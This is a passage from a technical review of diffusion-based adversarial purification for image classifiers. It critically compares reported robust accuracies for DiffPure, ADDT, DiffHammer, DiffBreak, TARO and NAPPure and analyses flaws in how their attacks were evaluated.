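$$\rho > \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon}.$$

The directions that satisfy this condition form a cap on a sphere around the image. Suppose the budget is 1 and the boundary is 0.25 away. An attacker who knows the draws can move four times as far as needed to reach the boundary. An EOT attack with a similarity of 0.17 moves only 0.17 towards the boundary and fails. It would succeed only on images where the boundary is closer than about a sixth of the budget.

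Yuezhang and Wei tested the model on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier by gradually turning random perturbations towards the adversarial direction while keeping their length constant. For a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the range between the two directions. The model predicts this kind of sudden drop at the edge of a cap.

For the purifier, the remainder also fell as similarity rose, but none of the attacks with fresh draws had a similarity above 0.2, so there were no real attacks along most of the predicted curve. Yuezhang and Wei filled this gap with mixtures of the fixed-draw attack and random noise. Real attacks did more damage than mixtures with the same similarity, which suggests that real attacks also exploit curvature in the decision boundary that the model leaves out. Attack success is therefore not capped by the 0.29 limit on similarity.

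Low similarity between two attacks also does not prove that they exploit different weaknesses. In the example with the boundary at 0.25, up to 16 mutually perpendicular directions fit inside the cap, so two perturbations could both fool the purifier on the same draws and still have a similarity of zero.

### Is the remainder real protection?

In practice, an attacker does not normally know the random draws. Liu and colleagues describe their test as a hypothetical one for analysing purifiers, not a realistic threat. They accept that randomness makes purifiers more robust, and dispute only the claim that the purifier removes the perturbation.

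This differs from the masking interpretation in an important way. Let $e(\delta,\xi)$ be 1 if perturbation $\delta$ causes an error under draws $\xi$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[e(\delta,\xi)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\max_{\delta}\,e(\delta,\xi)\big].$$

The left side is the error rate that the best possible attacker can cause without knowing the draws, and the right side is the rate for an attacker who chooses the perturbation after seeing them. The two rates can differ even if both attackers have perfect gradients.

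Suppose a purifier tosses a coin to choose between two versions of itself. Each version has a perturbation that fools it, but no perturbation fools both. An attacker who knows the result of the toss always succeeds, so accuracy in the fixed-randomness test is 0%. Without that knowledge, no attacker can succeed more than half the time, so the 50% accuracy reflects real robustness. But if one perturbation fooled both versions and noisy gradients merely kept the attacker from finding it, the same 50% accuracy would be due to masking.

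*PurSAMERE* describes the fixed-randomness test as less practical but says it gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy. This holds for a perfect attack, but PGD may miss some adversarial examples, so with PGD the test only estimates that bound.

The dispute therefore depends on whether a single perturbation can fool the purifier under most draws. Liu and colleagues looked for one by averaging the attack direction over 128 known sets of draws. The resulting perturbation raised the classifier's loss much less than one built for a single known set. They take this as evidence against a direction that works for all draws, but they used a one-step gradient method on only 128 images, and a longer search might have found a more effective perturbation.

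*ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure, and adding steps or draws to the EOT attack did not lower it. But when Liu and colleagues went from 20 steps with 10 draws to 200 steps with 20, accuracy with the DDPM sampler fell from 47.27% to 41.02%. About six points of the original accuracy were therefore due to masking, and the result is still 24 points above the 16.80% with shared draws.

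In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) made the defence nearly deterministic by averaging its output over many purifications of the same image. EOT then targets the same function that classifies the image. Using 50 purifications instead of one lowered DDPM's robust accuracy from 40.20% to 35.29%, and that of DiffPure's own diffusion model from 45.69% to 42.75%. Clean accuracy rose by about seven and four points respectively.

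If the mismatch between EOT and a single run explained the whole remainder, removing it should have brought accuracy close to the 17–24% range, but accuracy stayed well above that. The comparison is imperfect because the average over 50 runs may be more robust than any single run. Liu and colleagues make the related argument that averaging over many draws may smooth the loss, while a fixed draw does not.

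Much of the remainder looks like real protection against an attacker who has one attempt and does not know the noise. It would not protect a system whose seed is public or predictable, or one that lets an attacker resubmit an image until a random noise draw fails to stop the attack.

A more decisive experiment would optimise one perturbation against hundreds of fixed draws until it stopped improving, then test it on new draws. If it fooled the purifier on most of the new draws, the remaining robustness would be due to masking. If it worked only on the original draws, the search needed more draws. If extensive searches, including some that do not use gradients, failed even on the original draws, that would be good evidence that the draws have no common weakness.

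The rest of the defence's robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the random draws, whether it is masking or real protection. This is a problem for the manifold-restoring argument, because restoration alone can account for at most the 17–24% accuracy that remains on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows the draws.

### More randomness

If randomness protects against attacks, adding more should help. Liu and colleagues added an extra random correction to DiffPure's reverse process, which raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%.

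Liu and colleagues give two reasons why this might work. More randomness makes the average gradient harder to estimate, though an attacker can overcome this by sampling more draws. It also widens the gap between the average attack direction and the best direction for any particular draw. More sampling cannot close that gap, so only this second effect would give lasting protection. A test with ten draws per gradient cannot separate the two effects.

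### Training the purifier on adversarial perturbations

Liu and colleagues propose to make purifiers less dependent on randomness by training them to remove attacks. Their method, adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT), fine-tunes an existing diffusion model in three steps:

1. It adds noise to a training image, denoises it in one step, and uses a classifier's gradient to find a perturbation that makes the classifier misread the result.
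2. It replaces the perturbation's values with Gaussian ones in the same order. The largest value becomes the largest Gaussian draw, the second largest becomes the second largest draw, and so on.
3. It mixes this pattern with ordinary noise and trains the network to recover the clean image.

The reordering keeps the pattern of the attack but gives it the range of values that a diffusion model expects. If $\varepsilon_\delta$ is the reordered noise and $\varepsilon$ is ordinary Gaussian noise, the training input is

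$$x_t' = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\big(\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\,\varepsilon + \lambda\,\varepsilon_\delta\big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ never exceeds 0.3, so the adversarial pattern supplies at most 9% of the noise variance.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after ADDT when the attacker does not know the draws.

| Purifier | 20 steps, 10 draws (%) | 200 steps, 20 draws (%) |
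|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 47.27 → 51.46 | 41.02 → 46.19 |
| DDIM, ten denoising steps | 43.16 → 47.85 | 36.23 → 41.11 |
| DiffPure | 55.96 → 62.11 | 48.93 → 55.76 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Further training on ordinary noise, or on perturbations that did not target a classifier, did not improve DDPM, so the improvement comes from the adversarial patterns. The improvement was much smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy under the stronger attack rose only from 35.31% to 35.83%, which is within the sampling error.

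The results with known random draws are less clear. Liu and colleagues say that fine-tuning raised accuracy significantly in this setting. *PurSAMERE* reports a rise from 4.98% to 39.16% for DDIM, but only from 16.80% to 17.09% for DDPM. The two fine-tuned figures may have been swapped, since switching them would give both samplers a clear gain, but this is only a guess. If the DDIM figure is correct, ADDT made that purifier almost as robust with known draws as with unknown ones.

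These gains do not support the manifold argument, because ADDT learns from a classifier's mistakes as well as from natural images. It also made the diffusion model slightly worse at generating natural images, raising its FID from 3.2 to 5.2. When Liu and colleagues trained on raw $\ell_\infty$ perturbations without the reordering step, the FID rose to 13.6. Yet DDPM's robust accuracy at 8/255 after this training was 52.64%, slightly higher than with standard ADDT, although its accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks was lower.

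## Adaptive attacks: how the reported robustness fell

DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has fallen from 70.64% in 2022 to as little as 17.19%, although the purifier has not changed. An attacker who doesn't know the purifier's random draws still needs a useful gradient through it, and early attacks computed that gradient poorly. More accurate gradients lowered the figure to between 45% and 51%. Figures below that range come from tests that also changed what counts as a successful attack, so they are not comparable with the original 70.64%.

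### Why BPDA is weak against diffusion purifiers

Most early tests of purifiers used BPDA, usually approximating the purifier's derivative by the identity. Yuezhang and Wei link this choice to the assumption that a purifier returns an image close to the clean one, but their distance measurements contradict that assumption. The identity is also a poor approximation of a diffusion purifier's derivative, because purification shrinks a perturbation strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others.

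In the earlier two-direction example, ten purification steps kept 95% of a displacement along the manifold and 0.1% of one across it. Suppose the classifier's loss at the purified image rises at a rate of 1 along the manifold and 10 across it. BPDA passes this gradient back unchanged, so the attacker's perturbation points mostly across the manifold, and the purifier removes nearly all of that component. A perturbation of size 0.3 then raises the loss by only 0.03. The true gradient multiplies each component by the fraction that purification keeps, so it points almost entirely along the manifold. A perturbation of the same size in that direction raises the loss by 0.29.

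Tests on real purifiers show similar gaps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 81.45% under BPDA but 46.84% under PGD with gradients that pass through the denoising steps. They also tested GDMP, which pulls its output towards the input, in three versions: one with no pull, one with a pull based on squared pixel error, and one with a pull based on structural similarity. Under BPDA the three versions scored 75.23%, 75.59% and 74.02%, so the pull seemed harmless. With gradients through the purifier, they scored 38.44%, 24.06% and 6.88%.

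### Gradients through the whole purifier

For DiffPure's main results, Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method instead of BPDA, but those gradients are only as accurate as the numerical solver used to compute them. Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with ordinary back-propagation through a *surrogate process*, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that the computation fits in memory. The attacker uses the surrogate only to compute gradients, and the attack is still tested against the full purifier.

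The experiment isolates the effect of gradient accuracy by changing only how the gradient is computed in a PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 random draws per gradient. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used the adjoint method, and 62.93%, 50.12% and 46.84% when it used surrogates of 4, 10 and 20 denoising steps. For the deterministic probability-flow version, where the exact gradient fitted in memory, accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with the exact gradient.

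With the surrogate gradient, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD. Lee and Kim therefore recommend evaluating diffusion purifiers using PGD with EOT, with exact gradients where memory allows and surrogate gradients otherwise.

ADP provides a cleaner test, since the attacked version took at most eight purification steps and needed no surrogate. Its accuracy was 66.91% under BPDA, 59.53% under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD with EOT. The last figure matches the one quoted earlier from the CMAP paper, so the two are probably a single measurement. The SPSA results had suggested that BPDA missed much of the weakness of ADP without noise. The PGD with EOT result confirms this and extends the finding to ADP with noise.

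*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) saves the intermediate images and recomputes one segment of the purifier at a time, so memory use hardly grows with the number of steps. Its objective also rewards pushing the reverse process's intermediate images away from those of the forward process, which gives the attack a signal that does not have to travel back through the whole purifier. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.88%. Under the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, it fell from 78.58% to 64.06%, whereas Lee and Kim's attack had left it at 79.45%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it fell from 40.93% to 28.13%.

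The CIFAR-10 accuracies that Kang and colleagues report under DiffAttack itself are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that they ran this attack on 128 images, with a sampling error of about four points. Kassis and colleagues also say that the DiffPure experiments still used the adjoint method. If so, the extra objective was compensating for a poor gradient.

The next table collects the evaluations that purify the final attacked image once. The two classifiers are WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16.

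| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack | Smaller classifier (%) | Larger classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 draws | 70.64 | 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 46.84 | 51.13 |
| Kang and colleagues | Segments, or adjoint (disputed) | DiffAttack | 46.88 | 45.31 |
| *ADBM* | Exact | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | – | 45.83 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, with corrections | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 draws | 48.05 | – |

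The 45.83% from *ADBM* is probably for a larger classifier than Lee and Kim's similar 46.84%, because the earlier results listed beside it are 71.29% and 51.13%. The exact gradient therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points compared with the surrogate. The later evaluations still agree well, given how much their attacks differ, and they put DiffPure more than 20 points below its original figure.

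Weak attacks stayed in use so long partly because stronger ones need so much computation. Lee and Kim estimate that one experiment with 30 network evaluations per gradient would take almost ten days on an A100 graphics processor. Attackers without access to gradients do much worse. Kang and colleagues measured robustness of 83.37% under SPSA and 82.81% under Square, two attacks that only query the system.

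*ADBM* also reports that DiffPure with the DDIM sampler kept 41.21% accuracy using 100 denoising steps and 41.41% using one. An attacker can differentiate through a single step without the gradient vanishing over a long loop, so the purifier's length cannot explain the remaining 41%. The forward noise is a more likely explanation, since in the previous section DDIM lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

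### Faults in supposedly exact gradients

Kassis and colleagues examined earlier code for computing gradients through purifiers and found faults in every implementation. One fault comes from rounding. When the code recomputes a step during back-propagation, it can give the score network a slightly different time value from the one used in the original run. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error grew with the number of steps, and at DiffPure's usual setting it was as large as the gradient.

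Earlier attacks on purifiers that use the input as a guide had another fault. In GDMP, the input affects the result both as the starting point and through the guidance at every step, but these attacks accounted only for the starting point. MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier, is an extreme case because it starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so an attack that ignores the guidance misses almost all of the input's influence on the output. The original evaluation gave MimicDiffusion 92.67% robust accuracy. When the attack accounted for the guidance, robust accuracy fell to 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

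Kassis and colleagues also found that gradients remained noisy with the usual 10 to 20 random draws and became reasonably stable at about 64. Their toolkit, DiffBreak, processes the draws in parallel, which made 128 practical.

Kassis and colleagues present their 48.05% accuracy for DiffPure as a 14-point improvement over the 62.11% of Liu and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues also report 62.11% as the accuracy after ADDT fine-tuning, compared with 55.96% before it. If Kassis and colleagues used the fine-tuned figure by mistake, the improvement is about eight points.

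### Resubmission and majority votes

Suppose an attacked image gets the wrong label in 10% of purifications. A test that purifies it once will usually count it as robust. An attacker who submits it ten times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} = 0.65,$$

and with 20 tries the probability is 0.88. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, call this resubmission risk and argue that evaluations should purify each image several times.

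Over a whole test set, purifying each image once gives a fair estimate of how often a single run succeeds, so Kassis and colleagues go too far in calling a single purification statistically invalid. But it does not show how the failures are distributed across images. If every image fails in 10% of runs, accuracy is 90% for one run but 35% when the defence must succeed in all ten runs. If a tenth of the images always fail and the rest never do, accuracy is 90% under both rules. Evaluating with a single purification therefore inflates the reported robustness when the attacker can try again, as a spammer usually can.

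*Worst-case robustness* counts an image as robust only if none of $N$ purifications gets the wrong label. *Majority-vote robustness* instead uses the most common label among the $N$. For CIFAR-10 with the larger classifier and $N=10$, Kassis and colleagues report these results:

| Purifier | Attack | Worst case (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffPure | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 17.19 | 39.45 |
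| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| GDMP | AutoAttack, exact gradients | 7.03 | 16.80 |

Under the worst-case rule, the test purifies the image ten times at each of up to 100 attack steps and stops at the first error, so an image may have to be classified correctly after each of 1,000 purifications. This helps explain why DiffPure scores only 32.81% against BPDA under this rule, but above 80% when the test uses a single purification of the final image.

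The worst-case figures also lack a proper baseline. Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure's clean accuracy at 89.06% with one purification per image. A vote over 128 purifications raised this to 92.19%, so some clean images must be misclassified in some runs but not others. Purifying each clean image 1,000 times would therefore produce many errors even without an attack. The fall from 89.06% to 17.19% combines damage from the attack with the purifier's random errors.

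Increasing the number of purifications per step from 10 to 128 left DiffPure's worst-case accuracy almost unchanged, at 17.58%. About one image in six seems to have a very small chance of failing in any run, even under attack.

Majority voting removes most of the benefit of resubmission, but stopping at the first success still favours the attacker when the vote is small. Suppose the defence misclassifies an image in 30% of runs. A vote over ten runs then has six or more errors only 4.7% of the time. An attack that took a vote at each of 100 steps, with the same failure rate throughout, and counted the first wrong vote as a success would succeed 99% of the time, although a fresh vote would almost always be right.

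Voting over more purifications is less prone to such accidents. With 128 purifications, majority-vote accuracy rose to 47.72% for DiffPure and 32.81% for GDMP, even though the attacker also had better gradients. For DiffPure, 47.72% is probably a fairer estimate of what voting can achieve than 39.45%. Voting at this scale is slow: purifying one CIFAR-10 image 128 times took about 27 seconds on an A100, compared with 5 seconds for a single purification.

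On ImageNet at 4/255, with votes over eight purifications, worst-case accuracy ranged from 12.11% to 21.09% and majority-vote accuracy from 29.69% to 32.83% under the standard attack.

### The dispute between DiffHammer and DiffBreak

Wang and colleagues blame earlier attacks' failures on the averaging in EOT. They argue that one perturbation can fool some purifications of an image but not others, so averaging the gradients of both groups pulls the attack towards purifications it can't fool. Their attack, DiffHammer, estimates which purifications are vulnerable and gives their gradients more weight. Wang and colleagues report that defences kept less than 30% accuracy when they evaluated ten purifications.

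DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's worst-case accuracy to 22.66%, compared with 36.91% for PGD with ordinary averaging. Kassis and colleagues inspected the code and attribute much of this gap to a bug. To save memory, the attack computed gradients for coarse denoising steps but evaluated them at images saved from a run with finer steps. In their test, the resulting error was about as large as the correct gradient.

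With the gradients repaired, DiffHammer reduced accuracy to 10.16%, while ordinary averaging, now run within AutoAttack, reduced it to 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues dismiss the remaining difference as random variation, but it amounts to 18 of 256 images, more than twice the sampling error. Under majority voting, DiffHammer's advantage on DiffPure shrank to three images. On GDMP it was the weaker attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.80% for ordinary averaging.

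These results make sense if selective weighting helps the attacker when fooling one run is enough, but can hurt when the attacker must fool most runs. The bug accounted for only part of DiffHammer's reported advantage.

Kassis and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that purifications do not divide into fixed vulnerable and invulnerable groups, because an attack with accurate gradients can reshape the purifier's output. Yet for any given perturbation, some runs fail and others do not. Attack directions for different random draws also have low similarity, as described in the previous section, so the draws plausibly have different weaknesses.

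### What the DiffBreak theorem proves

The theoretical objection rests on a theorem about what an attack optimises. Let $p(u\mid x)$ be the density of purified images $u$ when the input is $x$. The average probability of a wrong label is

$$Q(x) = \int \Pr(\text{wrong label}\mid u)\;p(u\mid x)\,du.$$

The classifier's term does not contain $x$, so under suitable smoothness conditions the gradient is

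$$\nabla_x Q(x) = \int \Pr(\text{wrong label}\mid u)\;\nabla_x\,p(u\mid x)\,du.$$

An attack can therefore raise $Q$ only by changing the distribution of purified images. The proof also shows that averaging gradients over many purifications, as PGD with EOT does, estimates this quantity. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the attack targets the score model and forces it to generate adversarial samples.

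The formula is correct, but it is little help in predicting whether an attack will succeed, because the theorem gives no lower bound on how far $Q$ can rise within a given budget. For example, the theorem covers a purifier that turns every input into the same grey square. For that purifier, $p(u\mid x)$ does not depend on $x$, so the gradient is zero and the attack achieves nothing.

The attack also does not require the score model to make any errors. If the score were exact, every purified image would be natural, but the same gradient could still steer the purifier towards natural images of another class. The theorem therefore does not prove that successful attacks produce unnatural images. Its notation also treats the network's weights as functions of the input, but an attack changes only the input, not the weights.

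Attackers with accurate gradients cut DiffPure's accuracy from about 90% to below 50%, which contradicts the premise that they cannot steer how purification returns an image to the data manifold. Researchers would need to examine the purified images, for example by asking people to label them, to find out whether the attacks exploit errors in the score or ambiguity between classes.

### Low-frequency changes

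Kassis and colleagues also tested changes that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels. They expected these to survive random noise better than the fine-grained changes that standard attacks produce. They limited the changes using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, instead of a norm, and took the threshold of 0.05 from earlier work.

Under majority voting, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.73% with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one. On ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 0% with all three classifiers tested. GDMP's robust accuracy was between 0% and 0.39% across both datasets.

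An image within the LPIPS limit can differ from the original by far more than 8/255 in individual colour values, so these figures are not comparable with 17.19% or 39.45%. They do show that some changes that pass a perceptual test can defeat majority voting. How much this matters depends on whether people would still see the original object and notice nothing odd, which LPIPS only approximates. Adversarial training does not solve the problem either. In the DiffPure experiments, an adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of only 0.78%.

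### Later defences and the tests behind them

Lee and Kim's own defence purifies an image eight times, with light noise in the first passes and heavier noise in the last two, and averages over ten such runs. It scored 55.82% with the smaller classifier, nine points above DiffPure, but that figure is probably too high because the attack was weak. One run takes 470 denoising steps, and the strongest surrogate in their tests used only seven. For DiffPure, a surrogate that replaced 100 steps with four had inflated accuracy by at least 16 points.

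*ADBM* (Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model) addresses a mismatch in DiffPure, which learns to denoise clean images but has to denoise attacked ones. ADBM fine-tunes the network on a path from the noised attacked image to the clean original. Let $\epsilon_a$ be the adversarial perturbation, $\sigma_t$ the standard deviation of the noise at step $t$ after dividing out the shrinkage, and $T$ the step at which denoising starts. On that scale, the training input is

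$$x_0 + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_T^2}\,\epsilon_a .$$

The input contains the whole perturbation at $t=T$, as a noised attacked image does, and none of it at $t=0$, so the network learns to remove the perturbation gradually along with the noise.

*ADBM* reports an average robustness gain of 4.4 points over DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with similar clean accuracy. Its test is good for single runs because it uses exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 draws. The result supports a claim about robustness in a typical purification run, but not against an attacker who resubmits images. Because ADBM trains on adversarial perturbations, its gain is not evidence that knowledge of natural images alone is enough to defend a classifier.

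Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, return to a purifier that needs no attacked training images. TARO denoises the current image at several noise levels and moves it towards a combination of the results. With a coarse estimate $u_c$ from high noise and a fine estimate $u_f$ from low noise, the target is

$$u_\gamma = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f-u_c).$$

The coarse estimate suppresses more of the attack than the fine one, but it also loses more detail. A $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 blends the two estimates, while a $\gamma$ above 1 exaggerates their difference. A supporting proposition splits the target's error into a systematic part and a random part, but does not bound either for inputs that an attacker chooses.

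TARO is easy to test badly. At each step it treats the target as a constant $c$ and reduces $\|c-x\|^2$. With plain gradient descent and step size $\eta$, the update is

$$x_{i+1} = (1-2\eta)\,x_i + 2\eta\,c(x_i).$$

The target depends on $x_i$, so the true derivative includes the derivative of $c$. If the attacker's software also treats $c$ as constant, the derivative is $1-2\eta$ times the identity. If $\eta$ is below one half, a PGD attack that uses only the gradient's sign is then identical to BPDA with the identity function, even though the code appears to differentiate through the whole purifier.

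Wesego and Rooshenas recognise this problem and say that reliable tests must keep the gradients through the inner optimisation. They evaluated TARO with PGD, BPDA and AutoAttack, each with EOT, and with DiffBreak. They report better robustness than earlier purifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while $\ell_2$ attacks were harder to handle without an extra stabilising term. This protocol is much better than the one behind DiffPure's original figures. But DiffPure, GDMP and MimicDiffusion all looked strong until other researchers attacked them, so TARO's advantage will be more convincing if it holds up when other researchers attack it too.

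### Comparison with adversarial training

DiffPure originally reported higher robust accuracy than adversarially trained networks that used no extra data. Lee and Kim found the opposite on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the best adversarially trained networks in their comparison had 66.01% robust accuracy with the smaller architecture and 69.97% with the larger one, against 46.84% and 51.13% for DiffPure. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the two approaches were almost equal, at 39.11% for adversarial training and 38.71% for DiffPure, but DiffAttack later reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 28.13%.

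The gap has since grown. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 list has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, which beats DiffPure by about 25 points or more under attack and slightly on clean images. The model is an ordinary network that gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image. Its accuracy under the worst-case rule for that attack is therefore also 75.28%, compared with 17.19% for DiffPure. ADBM's average gain of 4.4 points is too small to change this comparison.

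Combining adversarial training with purification did not help in Lee and Kim's tests. One adversarially trained classifier had 69.03% accuracy under PGD without purification. Adding a diffusion purifier lowered this to 58.24% at DiffPure's usual noise level and to 52.97% with twice as many noising steps. Diffusion models have been more useful as a source of training images. *ADBM* cites work that improved adversarial training by adding many generated images, although the resulting classifiers still generalised poorly to types of attack not used in training.

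## Tests on other data, other perturbations and other media

A purifier can fail because its score model was trained on the wrong data, because it was designed for the wrong kind of perturbation, or because it erases detail that the task needs, although advocates expect one purifier to work against unfamiliar attacks and with any classifier. In many of the tests below, the attacker did not know about the purifier. The accuracy figures from these tests are therefore much higher than those in the previous section, and they are weak evidence of how well purification works against attackers who do know.

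### Purifying images from another dataset

The score points towards the images the model was trained on, wherever the input came from. Suppose a model trained on the circle of radius 1 from the earlier example is applied to new data on a circle of radius 1.2. At $\sigma = 0.1$, one denoising step moves a clean new point to radius 0.996, just as it would move an old point that an attack had pushed to radius 1.2. This does no harm if the class depends on the angle, but if the class depends on the radius, purification removes the information that determines it, even without an attack.

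Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, swapped purifiers between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. They ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on the classifier alone. They compared DiffPure with DISCO and their own MAEP, two ordinary networks that learn to turn attacked images into clean ones. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then under attack.

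| Test images | Purifier | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 89.58 / 89.45 | 94.50 / 69.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | DISCO | 89.26 / 85.33 | 89.78 / 87.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAEP | 92.30 / 88.73 | 91.58 / 84.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | DiffPure | 61.98 / 61.19 | 81.00 / 40.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | DISCO | 69.78 / 76.91 | 72.50 / 69.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | MAEP | 73.67 / 76.22 | 75.37 / 68.75 |

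DiffPure's robust accuracy fell by about 20 points in both directions. (Chen and Lu's text describes the fall from 89.45% to 69.00% as a test on CIFAR-100 images, but their table caption gives CIFAR-10. The caption must be right, since the undefended CIFAR-100 classifier reaches only 81.66%.)

Training on the wrong data does not fully explain this result. A score that pulls clean images towards the wrong manifold should lower clean accuracy, but clean accuracy rose by 5 and 19 points, almost to the level of the undefended classifiers. Chen and Lu do not explain this rise. Lighter purification in the transfer runs would explain both changes, since less noise had the same two effects on ADP. DiffPure's four transfer figures are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that it was tested on about 200 images.

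Chen and Lu's colour experiment tests the data distribution more directly. They recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the colour styles of 20 other images. The accuracy of the diffusion purifiers fell about twice as much as MAEP's. Chen and Lu point out that classifiers usually train on images with altered colours, while diffusion models do not, because such training would make them generate unnatural pictures. A classifier may therefore recognise an oddly coloured cat that the score model treats as an unlikely image and changes.

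DISCO and MAEP probably transfer better because they learn more about attacks than about images. An MAEP trained on CIFAR-10 kept 70.62% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. But when trained and tested on CIFAR-100, both networks did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The attacker uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about that label, and a network trained to subtract it may benefit. This advantage could disappear if the attacker computed gradients through the purifier, which Chen and Lu did not test.

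The table also shows a loss of detail unrelated to transfer. When the training data matched, DiffPure lowered clean accuracy by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 20 on CIFAR-100. Telling 100 classes apart requires finer distinctions, although the CIFAR-100 diffusion model may also have been less accurate.

### Perturbations that are not added noise

DiffPure tends to return natural images whose pixel values are close to the input's. This helps against attacks that change each colour value slightly, but other changes can move an image much further and still leave it recognisable. A patch of 7 by 7 pixels covers less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, yet it can move the image an L2 distance of 12.1, about seven times the maximum for an attack that changes each value by at most 8/255. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes all 3,072 values by 1, an L2 distance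 of 55.

*NAPPure* tests three such attacks on 512 images per dataset, including GTSRB, which covers 43 types of traffic sign. The blur attack averages each pixel with its neighbours, using weights that the attacker adjusts. The occlusion attack fills a patch in the centre of the image. The distortion attack moves pixels by up to 1.2 positions on GTSRB and 3 on CIFAR-10, with smoothing to make the result look natural. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

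| Dataset | Perturbation | No defence | DiffPure | NAPPure, type known | NAPPure, type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Blur | 57.42 | 61.52 | 86.91 | 76.17 |
| GTSRB | Occlusion | 13.67 | 46.29 | 74.22 | 57.23 |
| GTSRB | Distortion | 1.56 | 21.88 | 51.37 | 37.37 |
| GTSRB | Added, 24/255 | 3.12 | 60.74 | 83.20 | 66.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 9.57 | 59.38 | 66.40 | 60.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Occlusion | 10.74 | 69.73 | 76.75 | 76.37 |
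| CIFAR-10 | Distortion | 0.00 | 23.06 | 48.24 | 25.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added, 8/255 | 0.00 | 79.10 | 82.81 | 76.56 |

NAPPure's remedy is to model the perturbation itself. Let $f(x,\varepsilon)$ be the result of applying a blur, patch or distortion with parameters $\varepsilon$ to a clean image $x$. Given an attacked image $x_a$, NAPPure searches for $x$ and $\varepsilon$ together by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,n}\big\|D(x+\sigma n;\sigma)-x\big\|^2 + \lambda_1\,\phi(\varepsilon) + \lambda_2\,\big\|x_a-f(x,\varepsilon)\big\|^2,$$

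where $n$ is Gaussian noise and $D$ is the diffusion model's denoiser. The first term is small when $x$ is a likely image. The second penalises large perturbations, and the third is small when applying the perturbation to $x$ reproduces the input. The search starts from the attacked image with no perturbation and usually alternates between updating $x$ and $\varepsilon$ for 500 steps.

The exact reverse process described earlier favours images for which $\|x-x_a\|^2$ is small, so it penalises the original image heavily if a distortion has moved many pixels. The third term in NAPPure measures the distance after applying the distortion, so the original image fits well as long as the search finds the right parameters.

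If the perturbation is added noise and there is no penalty on $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ can account for any difference between $x$ and $x_a$. The objective then reduces to ordinary density ascent, which has to stop before it erases the differences between images. Running NAPPure for too long can also reduce its accuracy. Against occlusion on GTSRB, accuracy rose from 63.48% after 100 steps to 74.22% after 500, then fell to 60.74% after 1,000.

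Much of NAPPure's advantage comes from having the type of perturbation specified in advance. When the type isn't specified, NAPPure combines all four types and estimates how much of each to apply. This version averaged 59.72% across the four CIFAR-10 tests, compared with 57.82% for DiffPure. Its lead was larger on GTSRB, at 59.29% against 47.61%. On ImageNet, even with the type specified, NAPPure was only slightly better than DiffPure against blur (21.48% against 20.83%).

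*NAPPure* describes its attacks as white-box, but the published objective contains only the classifier, and the paper doesn't mention averaging over random draws. DiffPure's accuracy of 79.10% under the added perturbation is about 30 points higher than under attacks with good gradients, so the attack was probably weak. This makes DiffPure's failure against distortion more convincing, since even a weak attack caused it, but leaves NAPPure's own robustness uncertain.

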